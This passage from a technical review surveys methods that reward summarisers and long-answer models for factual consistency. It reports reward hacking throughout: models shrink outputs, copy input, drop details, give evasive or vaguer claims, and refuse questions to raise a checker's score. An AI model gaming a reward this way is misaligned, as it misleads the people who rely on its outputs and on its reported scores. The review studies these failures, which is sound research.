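| XSum reference | 99.3 | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

The share of fully supported summaries doubled, rising by 29 points, and the summaries also conveyed the main idea better and were more concise. Roit and colleagues give margins of error of about 5 points, calculated as if the three ratings of each summary were independent. The true margins are probably wider, but not wide enough to explain the gain.

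Filtering achieved little, perhaps because the model still learned from many references that the articles did not fully support. The classifier accepted 60% of the references in the training data, but raters found only 24% of those in the test sample fully supported. If the two sets are similar, at least 60% of the references that passed the filter contained something unsupported.

### Why the classifier accepted 95% and people 57%

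The raters were stricter than the classifier with every model. By majority vote, they found unsupported content in 39 of the 100 summaries by the best model. Roit and colleagues examined the phrases the raters had objected to and found that the fault was local in 28 of the 39 summaries, usually an added name, number, place or role. Five summaries contradicted the article and five contained major hallucinations.

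One article mentions a Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary calls him the Irish ambassador. Roit and colleagues say that he was an Irish ambassador, but that the article doesn't support this description. The description may also be wrong, because a Kevin O'Malley was the United States ambassador to Ireland from 2014 to 2017. If the article is about him, many readers of the summary would wrongly think he represented Ireland.

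The classifier had accepted most of these summaries. According to Roit and colleagues, this is likely because the classifier's knowledge from pretraining can override what the article says. A classifier that associates O'Malley with an embassy may treat the title as supported. The summariser, another T5 model, probably learned similar associations from pretraining, so the classifier may be least reliable on the additions that the summariser tends to make.

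The classifier accepted 37 percentage points more summaries than the raters did before reinforcement learning and 38 points more afterwards, so this gap does not mean that the policy improved its score by fooling the classifier. If the classifier rarely rejects a summary that people would accept, the share of summaries with errors it can detect fell from about 36% to 5%, while the errors it misses stayed about as common. More training against the same classifier could therefore bring little further benefit.

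### Dropped details: caution or evasion?

Roit and colleagues also looked at how the summaries changed during training. They took 200 articles, collected summaries from the model with $\alpha = 0.2$ every 4,000 steps, and found 60 articles for which the classifier's verdict had changed between one version and the next. Nearly all of these changes were from "not entailed" to "entailed". The main statement and the people in it mostly stayed the same, and the wording changed in these ways, sometimes several at once:

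| Change | Articles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail dropped | 27 | Two people arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death | Two people arrested after a boy's death |
| Claim changed | 16 | An official says that Boko Haram is no longer a threat | An official denies that Boko Haram was behind an attack |
| Vaguer wording | 13 | Two astronauts "have landed in Florida" | Two astronauts "have returned to Earth" |
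| Detail replaced | 8 | A football manager and "striker Aaron Lennon" swore at fans | The manager and "team-mate Gary Caldwell" swore at fans |

The last example is one of the few in which the verdict changed for the worse. The cause of a changed verdict isn't always clear. In the manslaughter summary, for example, the boy's age also changed from three to four, and this could be why the classifier judged the summary to be entailed.

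Dropped details are the largest group, which is unsurprising because an article that entails a sentence also entails every weaker sentence that follows from it. An accurate classifier therefore never gives the weaker sentence a lower probability. Suppose the model could add "in October" to "The bridge should reopen" and would get the month right 95% of the time. If the classifier gives 0.95 to an entailed sentence and 0.05 to one with the wrong month, the expected log probability is −0.20 with the month and −0.05 without it, so only the KL term favors including the month.

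A summary loses nothing by omitting a detail that the article doesn't give. The astronauts who came back from a year on the space station in 2016 landed in Kazakhstan, so "Florida" was almost certainly an invention. "Returned to Earth" is true and keeps the news. But if the article named Kazakhstan, a better summary would have named it too, and the reward gives no extra credit for naming the right place rather than leaving it out.

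Another summary first reported that Afghan forces "have repelled an advance by Taliban fighters" on the city of Kunduz, and later only that they "have been battling" them. The second version is more accurate if the article leaves the outcome open, but if the article reports that the advance failed, it omits the main news and can fairly be called an "evasion".

Annotation guidelines differ on omissions. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* accepts a sentence even if it omits all specific details, so both Kunduz summaries could pass. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which studies models that soften or correct a document's claims, uses a stricter rubric. A summary may leave out peripheral details, such as the number of researchers, but it must state the central claim as firmly as the document does. The stricter rubric is more useful for testing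 a summariser trained on entailment because it separates harmless omissions from those that matter.

By that standard, most of the omissions seem harmless. The dropped details were typically times, places and the like, and raters found that summaries captured the main idea more often after training. However, the raters were not asked about useful secondary details, and the question about conciseness favoured summaries without them. The ratings are therefore not enough to tell whether readers lost details they would have wanted. Omissions also matter more in some subjects than in others, since a doctor needs to know which lung is affected but a news reader can do without the name of a landing site.

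### The smallest model

With the smallest T5 model (220 million parameters), the same reward led to reward hacking. The share of entailed summaries rose, but the summaries shrank to about half the length of the references. Under the same settings, summary length hardly changed for the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters.

Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may be better able to satisfy both parts of the reward at once. They also suggest that, because the starting model grows with the policy, it may assign lower probability to uninformative summaries, which would make the KL term a better safeguard against them. Another possible reason is that the small model made more errors to begin with. The classifier accepted only 52% of its summaries before reinforcement learning, so writing less could increase its reward more.

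The small model did not collapse in another run, where its summaries averaged 17.7 words and the classifier accepted 80% of them. Raters judged 38% of a small reward-trained model's summaries fully supported, compared with 28% for CLIFF, an earlier method that trains a model to distinguish reference summaries from deliberately corrupted copies.

An experiment by Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, bears on the second explanation. They trained a T5 model of about the same size with the same entailment reward, but kept it close to a larger, three-billion-parameter T5 model instead of to its own starting point. Its summaries had higher ROUGE-2 scores than those of a small model kept close to its own starting point, and the classifier scored them as more consistent than the larger model's. This suggests that keeping the model close to a stronger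 one works better, although the comparison used only automatic scores.

### Comparison with a reward from human preferences

Roit and colleagues also trained their largest model on Reddit posts and compared it with the summariser that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human preferences. They then applied both to CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training.

| Material | Training | Entailed (%) | Q² | Words per summary |
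|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Likelihood only | 94.1 | 74.3 | 27.7 |
| Reddit | Entailment reward | 99.4 | 77.6 | 26.6 |
| Reddit | Human preferences | 94.6 | 74.2 | 37.1 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | Likelihood only | 92.5 | 69.5 | 30.1 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | Entailment reward | 95.0 | 71.1 | 28.2 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | Human preferences | 91.5 | 70.4 | 32.7 |

The entailment reward did best on both scores, but on Q² it beat the preference-trained model by only 3 points for Reddit and less than 1 for news. The preference-trained model's Reddit summaries are also 40% longer, which gives them more room for both errors and useful content. No human raters compared the two sets of summaries, so the experiment doesn't show which ones readers would prefer. The Reddit summaries also needed far less correction than those for XSum, since the classifier accepted 94% of them before any reinforcement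 learning.

### Later studies

Later research confirms that using a consistency checker as a reward reliably raises consistency scores, but it gives less support to the finding that the summaries also improve in other respects. In Tang and colleagues' study of clinical trial summaries, human ratings also rose, but the example they published became more consistent by dropping all its figures.

Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, made consistency one of four rewards, alongside coherence, fluency and relevance. All four scores came from UniEval, a model that rates a summary by answering a question about each quality. One version of the method always used the lowest score as the reward, so that the policy could not neglect any quality. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, this version raised consistency only from 0.952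 to 0.958, and relevance from 0.702 to 0.734. QuestEval, which was not part of the reward and also measures omissions, fell from 0.594 to 0.555. On a dataset of US bills, QuestEval rose slightly. The news result suggests that including a relevance score in the reward does not guarantee that a summary keeps the article's content.

Another shortcut, seen in more recent models, is to copy the input. Roit and colleagues had looked for copying but found little. The share of summary words that also occur in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the copied stretches remained short. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (2026) describes a model that began to copy its prompt word for word when Vectara's checker HHEM supplied the reward. After the developers added penalties, it produced repetitive structures instead. The final version had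 a hallucination rate of 0.6%, as measured by HHEM itself.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to write long answers to questions from retrieved passages, a task close to summarisation. The reward was the share of sentences that MiniCheck classified as supported. Before training, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model's own sentences were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied, so copying was an easy way to raise the reward. The table shows the results of GRPO training, in percent except for the number of words. An empty sentence is one that already follows from the question, and the last column shows how often the answers contained the expected facts.

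| Training | Reward | Words | Copied text | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 74 | 38.8 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 14 | 72.8 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 60 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copying penalty | 92.0 | 37 | 11.8 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Without a penalty, the model copied short answers. With a KL penalty, it copied no more than before, but it refused more often and wrote more empty sentences. With a penalty on copying, it declined to answer most questions. This weakness probably didn't show on XSum because the T5 models had learned from its references to use new wording and to write exactly one sentence, which leaves few sentences to copy or delete.

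Long answers also make credit assignment harder. GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence benefits from the well-supported sentences around it. Pham and colleagues calculated that GRPO would reinforce 72% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, and 76% of the supported sentences that the model had written itself, so the training signal hardly distinguished between them.

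Their remedy gives each sentence its own reward. A sentence earns credit only if less than half of it is copied, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. The algorithm then compares it with every other sentence in the eight answers sampled for that question. Training this way lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46% in the median case across four models and five datasets. People who checked answers to 250 questions found 24.8% of the sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. But the method gives no credit for declining to answer, so the models refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer.

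Other researchers have tried to penalize omissions. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025), the reward for a clinical note combines the share of its claims that are correct with the share of expected claims it includes. *ASCRIBE* (2026) likewise combines a reward for support by the transcript with one for completeness. Unlike the entailment reward of Roit and colleagues, both methods require a list of what the note should contain.

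Length can stand in for completeness and is easier to measure. For evaluation, *ScholarSum* (2026) multiplies the MiniCheck score by $\exp(1 - r/c)$ when the summary's length $c$ is less than the reference's length $r$. A summary half as long as its reference keeps only 37% of its score, so this penalty would have revealed the collapse of the small T5 model. But the largest model's summaries had 18 words against 23 in XSum's references, so the penalty would also have cut their scores by about a quarter, even though raters had judged them more concise and more likely to capture the main idea.

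## Training on ranked pairs of summaries instead of scores

Roit and colleagues took their reward from a single large checker. A developer who wants to combine several checkers has to put their scores on a common scale. One checker may score nearly every summary between 0.80 and 0.95, while another uses the whole range from 0 to 1. If the developer simply adds the two scores, the second score will determine the result of almost every comparison.

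*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that reward models trained on human comparisons have a similar problem. Their training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same source, so adding a constant to all the scores for that source doesn't change the loss. Two such models' scores for the same source may therefore differ by an arbitrary amount, which would make the lower score meaningless.

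Training directly on scores can also be unstable. In early experiments by Ye and colleagues, models trained this way often lost abilities they had before training, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Avoiding it required a large summariser, a large checker and a lot of computing.

Some researchers use only the order in which a checker ranks summaries. They train the model with an objective, related to that of reinforcement learning, that makes higher-ranked summaries more probable relative to lower-ranked ones. The model typically writes these summaries once, before training, whereas in online reinforcement learning it keeps writing new ones for the checker to score. However, a ranking doesn't show how much worse one summary is than another, so an invented death toll can count no more than a slightly vague phrase.

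### Ranking several candidates

*Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning* (Chern, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ranked several candidate summaries of each article with one of two checkers. BARTScore is the log-probability a BART model assigns to the summary given the article. DAE splits each sentence into grammatical links between words, estimates whether the article supports each link, and uses the score of the weakest one.

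If $S_1$ is the best candidate, $S_2$ the next best and so on, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

where $f(S)$ is the summariser's log-probability for the summary, adjusted for length, and $\lambda$ is 1. Each candidate should thus lead the next by at least 1, the one after that by at least 2, and so on. Suppose three candidates, from best to worst, have values of −0.9, −0.5 and −2.5. The first pair adds $0.4 + 1 = 1.4$ to the loss, because the worse summary is more probable. The first and third candidates add $-1.6 + 2 = 0.4$, because the lead is too small, and the second and third add nothing.

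Chern and colleagues combined this loss with the maximum-likelihood loss and trained on only 1,000 articles from each dataset. For comparison, they trained the same models on candidates ranked by ROUGE. Human evaluators judged summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles and 200 XSum articles.

| Candidates ranked by | CNN/DM: ROUGE-1 | Fully supported (%) | Relevance (1–5) | XSum: ROUGE-1 | Fully supported (%) | Relevance (1–5) |
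|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 45.8 | 76 | 4.17 | 47.3 | 38 | 3.25 |
| BARTScore | 41.1 | 99 | 3.96 | 41.9 | 51 | 3.50 |
| DAE | 42.2 | 99 | 4.04 | 44.4 | 50 | 3.29 |

Ranking by either checker clearly produced more consistent summaries than ranking by ROUGE. The human evaluation didn't include the models from before this training, so part of the difference may be due to the ROUGE ranking making summaries less consistent. Copying may also explain some of the near-perfect result on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where summaries tend to stay close to the article's wording anyway.

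### Assuming that beam search is better

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, objected to any use of checkers in training, citing Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Beam search produces more faithful summaries than random sampling on average, so they always labelled the beam-search summary as preferred and a randomly sampled one as rejected, then trained with DPO.

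On Reddit posts, this raised GPT-J's AlignScore from 89.2 to 91.6, while DPO on human preferences lowered it to 88.1. However, the rejected summaries were easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. Choi and colleagues sampled them from GPT-J at a temperature of 5, which makes unlikely words almost as probable as likely ones. They had an AlignScore of 25 and shared very few words with the references, so most were probably close to gibberish.

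People compared the new model's summaries of 100 posts with those of the model trained on human preferences. Choi and colleagues had chosen 50 posts on which the new model's summary had the higher AlignScore and 50 on which the other model's did. People preferred the new model's summary on 35 posts in the first group and 16 in the second. Their preferences therefore matched the higher AlignScore on 69 of the 100 posts, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Because the posts were chosen this way, the new model's total of 51 does not estimate how often readers would prefer it.

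The method failed badly when the rejected summary came from greedy decoding. GPT-J's AlignScore dropped to 52.0 and its ROUGE-L score to 0.9, which means its output shared almost no wording with the references. Choi and colleagues suspect that the two summaries in each pair were too similar. The labels were probably also worse, because a greedy summary is sometimes more accurate than a beam-search one. DPO does little to prevent this kind of failure, since its loss can fall even while the preferred summary becomes less probable.

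Even with random samples as the rejected summaries, repeated training had the side effect of making the model copy more and more from the posts over three rounds. Each round used the latest model's beam-search summaries as the preferred ones. In one published example, the third-round summary was nearly the same as the post's title.

### Labelling near-identical pairs with two checkers

Ye and colleagues also used DPO, but let checkers decide which summary was better. They took either the two most probable summaries from beam search or the best one from beam search and the greedy one. Such summaries have much the same style and structure, so a difference in accuracy stands out more. Take this invented pair about the Harwick bridge, where engineers found cracks in two of five supports:

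- A: "Engineers found cracks in two of the bridge's supports."
- B: "Engineers found cracks in all of the bridge's supports."

The first four words have the same probability in both summaries and cancel out of the DPO loss. The training signal comes only from "two" and "all" and the words after them, so it is close to the error.

Ye and colleagues chose two checkers that are fairly weak but fast. SBERTScore turns sentences into vectors that represent their meaning, finds the source sentence most similar to each summary sentence, and averages these similarities. The other checker is the version of SummaC with a small trained layer. With invented scores, they would label the pair as follows:

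| Checker | Summary A | Summary B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERTScore | 0.86 | 0.84 | A |
| SummaC | 0.81 | 0.22 | A |

Both checkers prefer A, so the pair enters the training data with A as the preferred summary. The lead of 0.02 counts as much as the lead of 0.59. If SBERTScore had given B a score of 0.87, the checkers would have disagreed and Ye and colleagues would have discarded the pair. In their experiments, they discarded between 27% and 37% of the pairs for this reason, depending on the model and dataset.

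The table shows AlignScore before and after training. For the last two columns, Ye and colleagues report whichever kind of pair worked better.

| Dataset | Model | Before | Human feedback | Beam search always preferred | Two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | BART | 61.9 | | 62.0 | 86.6 |
| XSum | GPT-J | 59.7 | | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| XSum | LLaMA | 86.1 | | 79.8 | 88.7 |
| XSum | DeepSeek | 82.5 | | 81.3 | 83.2 |
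| Reddit | BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 94.2 |
| Reddit | GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| Reddit | LLaMA | 91.4 | 90.2 | 86.4 | 93.5 |
| Reddit | DeepSeek | 89.1 | | 89.7 | 90.9 |

The largest gains came on XSum with BART and GPT-J, the two models that had learned from its flawed references. BART, with 0.4 billion parameters, scored slightly higher after this training than LLaMA, with three billion, did without it. DeepSeek gained less than one point. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because it reasons before writing the summary, and the checkers don't score mistakes in that reasoning.

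Label quality matters more when the two summaries in a pair are similar. For BART on XSum, training on pairs of a beam-search summary and a random sample gave an AlignScore of 72.0 with the checkers' labels and 66.4 with Choi and colleagues' rule. Training on pairs of a beam-search summary and a greedy summary, which are more similar, gave 86.1 with the checkers' labels and 36.3 with the rule.

Training on human feedback lowered AlignScore for all three models tested. This may be partly because raters give little weight to factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues found. The algorithm may also matter. Choi and colleagues found that the score fell 6 points for a GPT-J model trained with PPO on human preferences, but only 1 point for one trained with DPO. The result also depends on the checker, since Roit and colleagues found no fall for the summariser by Stiennon and colleagues when they used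 their entailment classifier.

### What each step contributes

Ye and colleagues also trained models with one checker at a time, and with both but without discarding disagreements. These are the AlignScores on XSum for pairs of the two best beam-search summaries:

| Model | Before | SBERTScore only | SummaC only | Both, all pairs | Both, agreed pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
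| GPT-J | 59.7 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| LLaMA | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek | 82.5 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |

Using a single checker sometimes made a model worse, while using both always improved it at least somewhat. Discarding pairs on which the checkers disagreed helped less consistently. Across both datasets and both kinds of pair, this filter raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in five, including all four for BART and GPT-J on Reddit posts. Those models already scored above 94 without the filter, so they had little to gain from cleaner labels, and the filter left them with less data.

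Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, rather than people, compare the overall quality of summaries of 500 documents from each dataset. It chose the new summaries over those from before training in 39% to 51% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and over those from human-feedback training in 39% to 43%. With 500 comparisons, chance could explain results between about 46% and 54%, but five of the eight results against the original models were below that range.

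The judge's explanations mostly mentioned that the other summaries contained more detail. Ye and colleagues found that their models left out some details, which reduces the risk of error. Models trained with Roit and colleagues' entailment reward also left out details. Without human ratings, it is unclear whether readers of Ye and colleagues' summaries would miss what was left out.

### When both checkers are wrong

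Discarding disagreements makes sense if the checkers rarely make the same mistake, and there is some evidence that different checkers have different weaknesses. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) reports that BARTScore is poor at detecting wrong names and other entity errors, while SummaC and FactCC are poor at detecting false links between statements. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) uses three checkers with different mechanisms for the same reason.

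However, the rate of agreement doesn't show how reliable the labels are. In one invented case with 100 pairs, each checker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. In a second invented case, also with 100 pairs, both checkers are wrong on the same 20 pairs, and each is independently wrong on 28% of the rest.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Correct labels among pairs kept |
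|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 64 | 4 | 32 | 94% |
| Shared blind spot | 42 | 26 | 32 | 62% |

The checkers disagree equally often in both cases, at a rate within the range that Ye and colleagues observed.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this. They write the score that checker $j$ gives to summary $y$ of source $x$ as

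$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)$$

where $q$ is the summary's true quality, $b_j$ is an offset that is the same for all summaries of the source, and $e_j$ is the remaining error. One can add any amount to $q$ and subtract it from every checker's $e_j$ without changing a single score. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish a good summary from one that all the checkers overrate. Comparing two summaries of the same source removes $b_j$, which is a real advantage of pairs, but leaves the errors in $e_j$.

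SBERTScore and SummaC probably both miss at least one kind of error, because they compare a summary sentence with one source sentence at a time. For example, two summaries of the Harwick article might differ on whether the council voted to close the bridge "after engineers found cracks" or "before engineers found cracks". The vote and the discovery are in different sentences of the article, and neither sentence alone shows which came first. If both checkers score the false version higher, the pair enters the training data with the wrong label.

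The evaluation may share some of these weaknesses. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six checkers, including SummaC and AlignScore. Harmless rewording noticeably changed the scores of both. Adding random sentences from the source to a faulty summary raised most checkers' scores, often by as much as correcting the error did. Adding phrases without content could also raise the scores of SummaC and the specialised checkers. Some of BART's 25-point gain may therefore come from features that raise the scores of both the labelling checkers and AlignScore.

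It is unlikely to be the whole explanation. BART's FactCC score also rose, from 65.7 to 83.3, and ChatGPT found more error-free summaries after training. In tests by Ramprasad and Wallace, GPT-4o-mini was much harder to mislead with added phrases than the specialised checkers, but it relied on its own knowledge when the source contradicted it.

Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because even accurate checkers can all give higher scores to shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues trained T5 summarisers on XSum with five separately pretrained entailment models, all of which had this bias. Averaging their scores did not prevent the summaries from becoming shorter and less specific.

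### Penalising only the faulty words

Near-identical pairs narrow down where an error is, but errors can also be marked directly. Huang and colleagues used about 112,000 summaries of news articles and chat conversations in which GPT-4o had marked any unsupported words. They trained models to imitate the summaries without marked words and compared three ways of learning from the rest.

Unlikelihood training minimises $-\log(1-p)$ for each marked word, where $p$ is the word's probability. Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary loss and minimises $\log p$. If $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the unlikelihood loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01, close to its minimum of zero. The gradient ascent loss falls from −0.69 to −4.6 and has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it by making an improbable word even less probable. This is probably why gradient ascent worked only when the marked words had a weight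 of 1%, and could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text at higher weights. Unlikelihood training remained stable at weights of up to 70%.

The third method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on faulty ones. It then adds a fraction of the first copy's parameter changes to the original model's parameters and subtracts a fraction of the second copy's changes.

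The table shows the results on XSum for two Llama models. GPT-4o rated the summaries' consistency.

| Training | 1 billion parameters: AlignScore | GPT-4o rating | 8 billion parameters: AlignScore | GPT-4o rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 85.5 | 3.88 | 90.6 | 4.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 85.8 | 3.84 | 90.9 | 4.63 |
| Unlikelihood | 89.5 | 4.10 | 91.9 | 4.70 |
| Task vector negation | 84.1 | 3.74 | 93.5 | 4.69 |

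Unlikelihood training was the only method that clearly helped both models. AlignScore is a more independent measure than GPT-4o, which also supplied the training labels. Huang and colleagues did not test how accurate those labels were or compare their methods with DPO, so it is unclear whether marking words works better than ranking pairs.

### Choosing a summary without further training

A developer can also use checkers to pick the best of several finished summaries, as FactReranker does for radiology reports, and leave the model unchanged. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, call their version of this ConSUM. The model writes 16 candidate summaries and another 64 that serve as substitutes for references. Each candidate receives two scores:

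- Consistency with the source, measured by FENICE or FIZZ, two checkers that split the summary into claims.
- Consensus, the average agreement with the 64 other summaries according to MENLI, an entailment-based score.

To make the scores comparable, ConSUM subtracts the mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards. Unlike a ranking, this preserves the relative size of the differences. The final score is weighted 75% consensus and 25% consistency.

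Consensus can expose random inventions. If the model makes up a cost for the bridge repairs, the figure will probably vary from one summary to the next, so few of the 64 will agree on any one figure. But if the model tends to repeat the same mistake, consensus will favor that mistake. The same objection applies to agreement between similar checkers.

With FENICE as the consistency checker, ConSUM raised the average FIZZ score of three summarisers from 16.9 to 27.8 on XSum and from 39.4 to 52.4 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Choosing summaries by FENICE alone gave 28.8 and 55.8, so consensus did not help on this measure. Consensus did improve agreement with the references as measured by MENLI, but ConSUM had also used MENLI to choose the summaries.

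Human raters saw little difference in factual consistency between the methods. On 50 CNN and Daily Mail articles, ConSUM with FENICE averaged 4.87 out of 5, BART's ordinary summaries 4.79, ConSUM with FIZZ 4.77, and choosing by consensus alone 4.74. BART's summaries of these articles left little room for improvement, and Soetedjo and colleagues did not collect human ratings for XSum, where errors are more common.

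ConSUM can't cause catastrophic forgetting, but it can only choose from summaries the model already writes. For every article, it has to generate 80 summaries, make 1,024 comparisons between them, and run 16 checks against the source. A model trained on ranked pairs needs the checkers only during training, and afterwards writes a single summary per article.

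## Meeting notes, long answers and agent memory: rewards for large language models

In most of the news studies, a model wrote one to three sentences about a single article. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried similar rewards on longer texts: meeting minutes, multi-paragraph answers, and the notes that an AI agent writes for its own later use. A longer text has room for more errors and gives the model more ways to raise its reward by leaving out facts or adding irrelevant ones.

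### Meeting summaries: checking the names

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index*, rewarded summaries of meetings for getting names right. A program finds the people, organisations, places and events named in the transcript and in the summary, then matches them as strings of letters. Five factors make up the index:

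$$\text{EHI} = \frac{e^{PH} + e^{EF}}{e^{PH} + e^{EF} + e^{NH} + e^{OF} + e^{LF}}$$

$EF$ measures names correctly taken from the transcript, and $PH$ measures added names that are correct and useful. The other three terms measure faults: $NH$ for wrong or unsupported names, $OF$ for dwelling on a few names, and $LF$ for leaving out important ones. A higher index is better, despite its name. Because of $PH$, the index can reward a correct name that the transcript doesn't contain.

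Katwe and colleagues say the index is 1 when a summary has none of the three faults, but this doesn't follow from the formula, because three faults of zero still add 3 to the denominator ($e^0 = 1$). If every factor is a share between 0 and 1, the index can only range from 0.20 to 0.64. The reported values go down to 0, so the factors must sometimes lie outside 0 to 1, but the paper gives no scale for them.

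The training data were transcripts from the ELITR Minuting Corpus, a collection of project meetings. The summariser, Flan-T5-Large, accepts at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and many transcripts exceed 10,000. It therefore summarised overlapping chunks separately, and a program joined the results. Training used a simple policy gradient with the index as the reward.

The index ranged from 0 to about 0.55 before training and from 0.3 to 0.6 afterwards. The F1 score for names shared with the human-written minutes was mostly below 0.5 before training and often between 0.6 and 1 afterwards. Katwe and colleagues give no averages. They report an inverse correlation between the two scores after training but interpret it as the two rising together.

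In their example, the first summary mentions "a new deal between IBM and Oracle to expand into Asian markets", although IBM does not occur in the transcript. After training, the summary mentions an "existing agreement with Oracle and Microsoft about service expansion", and the index rises from 0.12 to 0.52. The index doesn't measure whether the agreement was new or existing, or what it was about. It would also miss the errors in "The Harwick council approved a second crossing" and "Dana Price found the cracks", which are false but contain no wrong names. Katwe and colleagues acknowledge that a second index is needed for relations. The corpus is also an odd choice for testing names, because its developers replaced most names with placeholders such as PERSON14, which an ordinary name-finding program may not recognise.

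The same team had submitted four other models, which did poorly in an outside test. In *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge*, Shinde, Besacier and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to score the minutes these models wrote. For adequacy, meaning coverage of the main topics, the models averaged between 1.00 and 1.08 on a scale from 1 to 5, while minutes written by GPT-4 averaged 3.67. On the shorter European Parliament sessions, the best of the four scored 2.96 and GPT-4 scored 4.78.

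GPT-4 may favour its own minutes, and its adequacy scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with earlier human ratings. But the lengths also suggest that the four models' minutes were inadequate. On the project meetings, they averaged 36 to 78 words, compared with 429 for the human-written minutes. Shinde and colleagues did not test the same models without the reward, so the problem may be the small models rather than the index. They also did not count factual errors, so the test can't show whether the few sentences the models wrote were accurate.

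### Long answers: precision, detail and relevance

A developer who rewards a model for accurate long answers from its own knowledge meets the same problem as one who rewards consistent summaries. The obvious reward is precision, the share of the answer's claims that are correct. Suppose a model can make 20 claims about a person, of which four each have a 98% chance of being correct and the other 16 each have a 75% chance. If it states all 20, about 16 will be right, for a precision of 0.80. If it states only the four, its expected precision is 0.98. The reward therefore favours the shorter answer, which leaves out about 12 correct claims to avoid about four wrong ones.

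Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this in their experiments, along with a less obvious problem. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward therefore has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, B$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number that a web search supports. The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. $B$ is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one by the original model, and 0 otherwise.

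The table applies this reward to three invented answers about Wildes, assuming that only the second one beats the original model's answer.

| Answer | Precision | $\lambda=0$, $\mu=0$ | $\lambda=0$, $\mu=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct claim about him | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 20 claims about him, 19 correct | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
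| 50 correct claims about immigration law | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.37 |

With the relevance term, the useful answer scores slightly higher than the irrelevant one, but a large weight on detail makes the irrelevant one score higher again. The 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero halves the score of an answer with a single correct claim and barely affects one with 50.

Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, first on its own most accurate answers and then by GRPO with different versions of the reward. They cut the time needed to check an answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o chose between each model's answers and the original model's.

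| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
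| All three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

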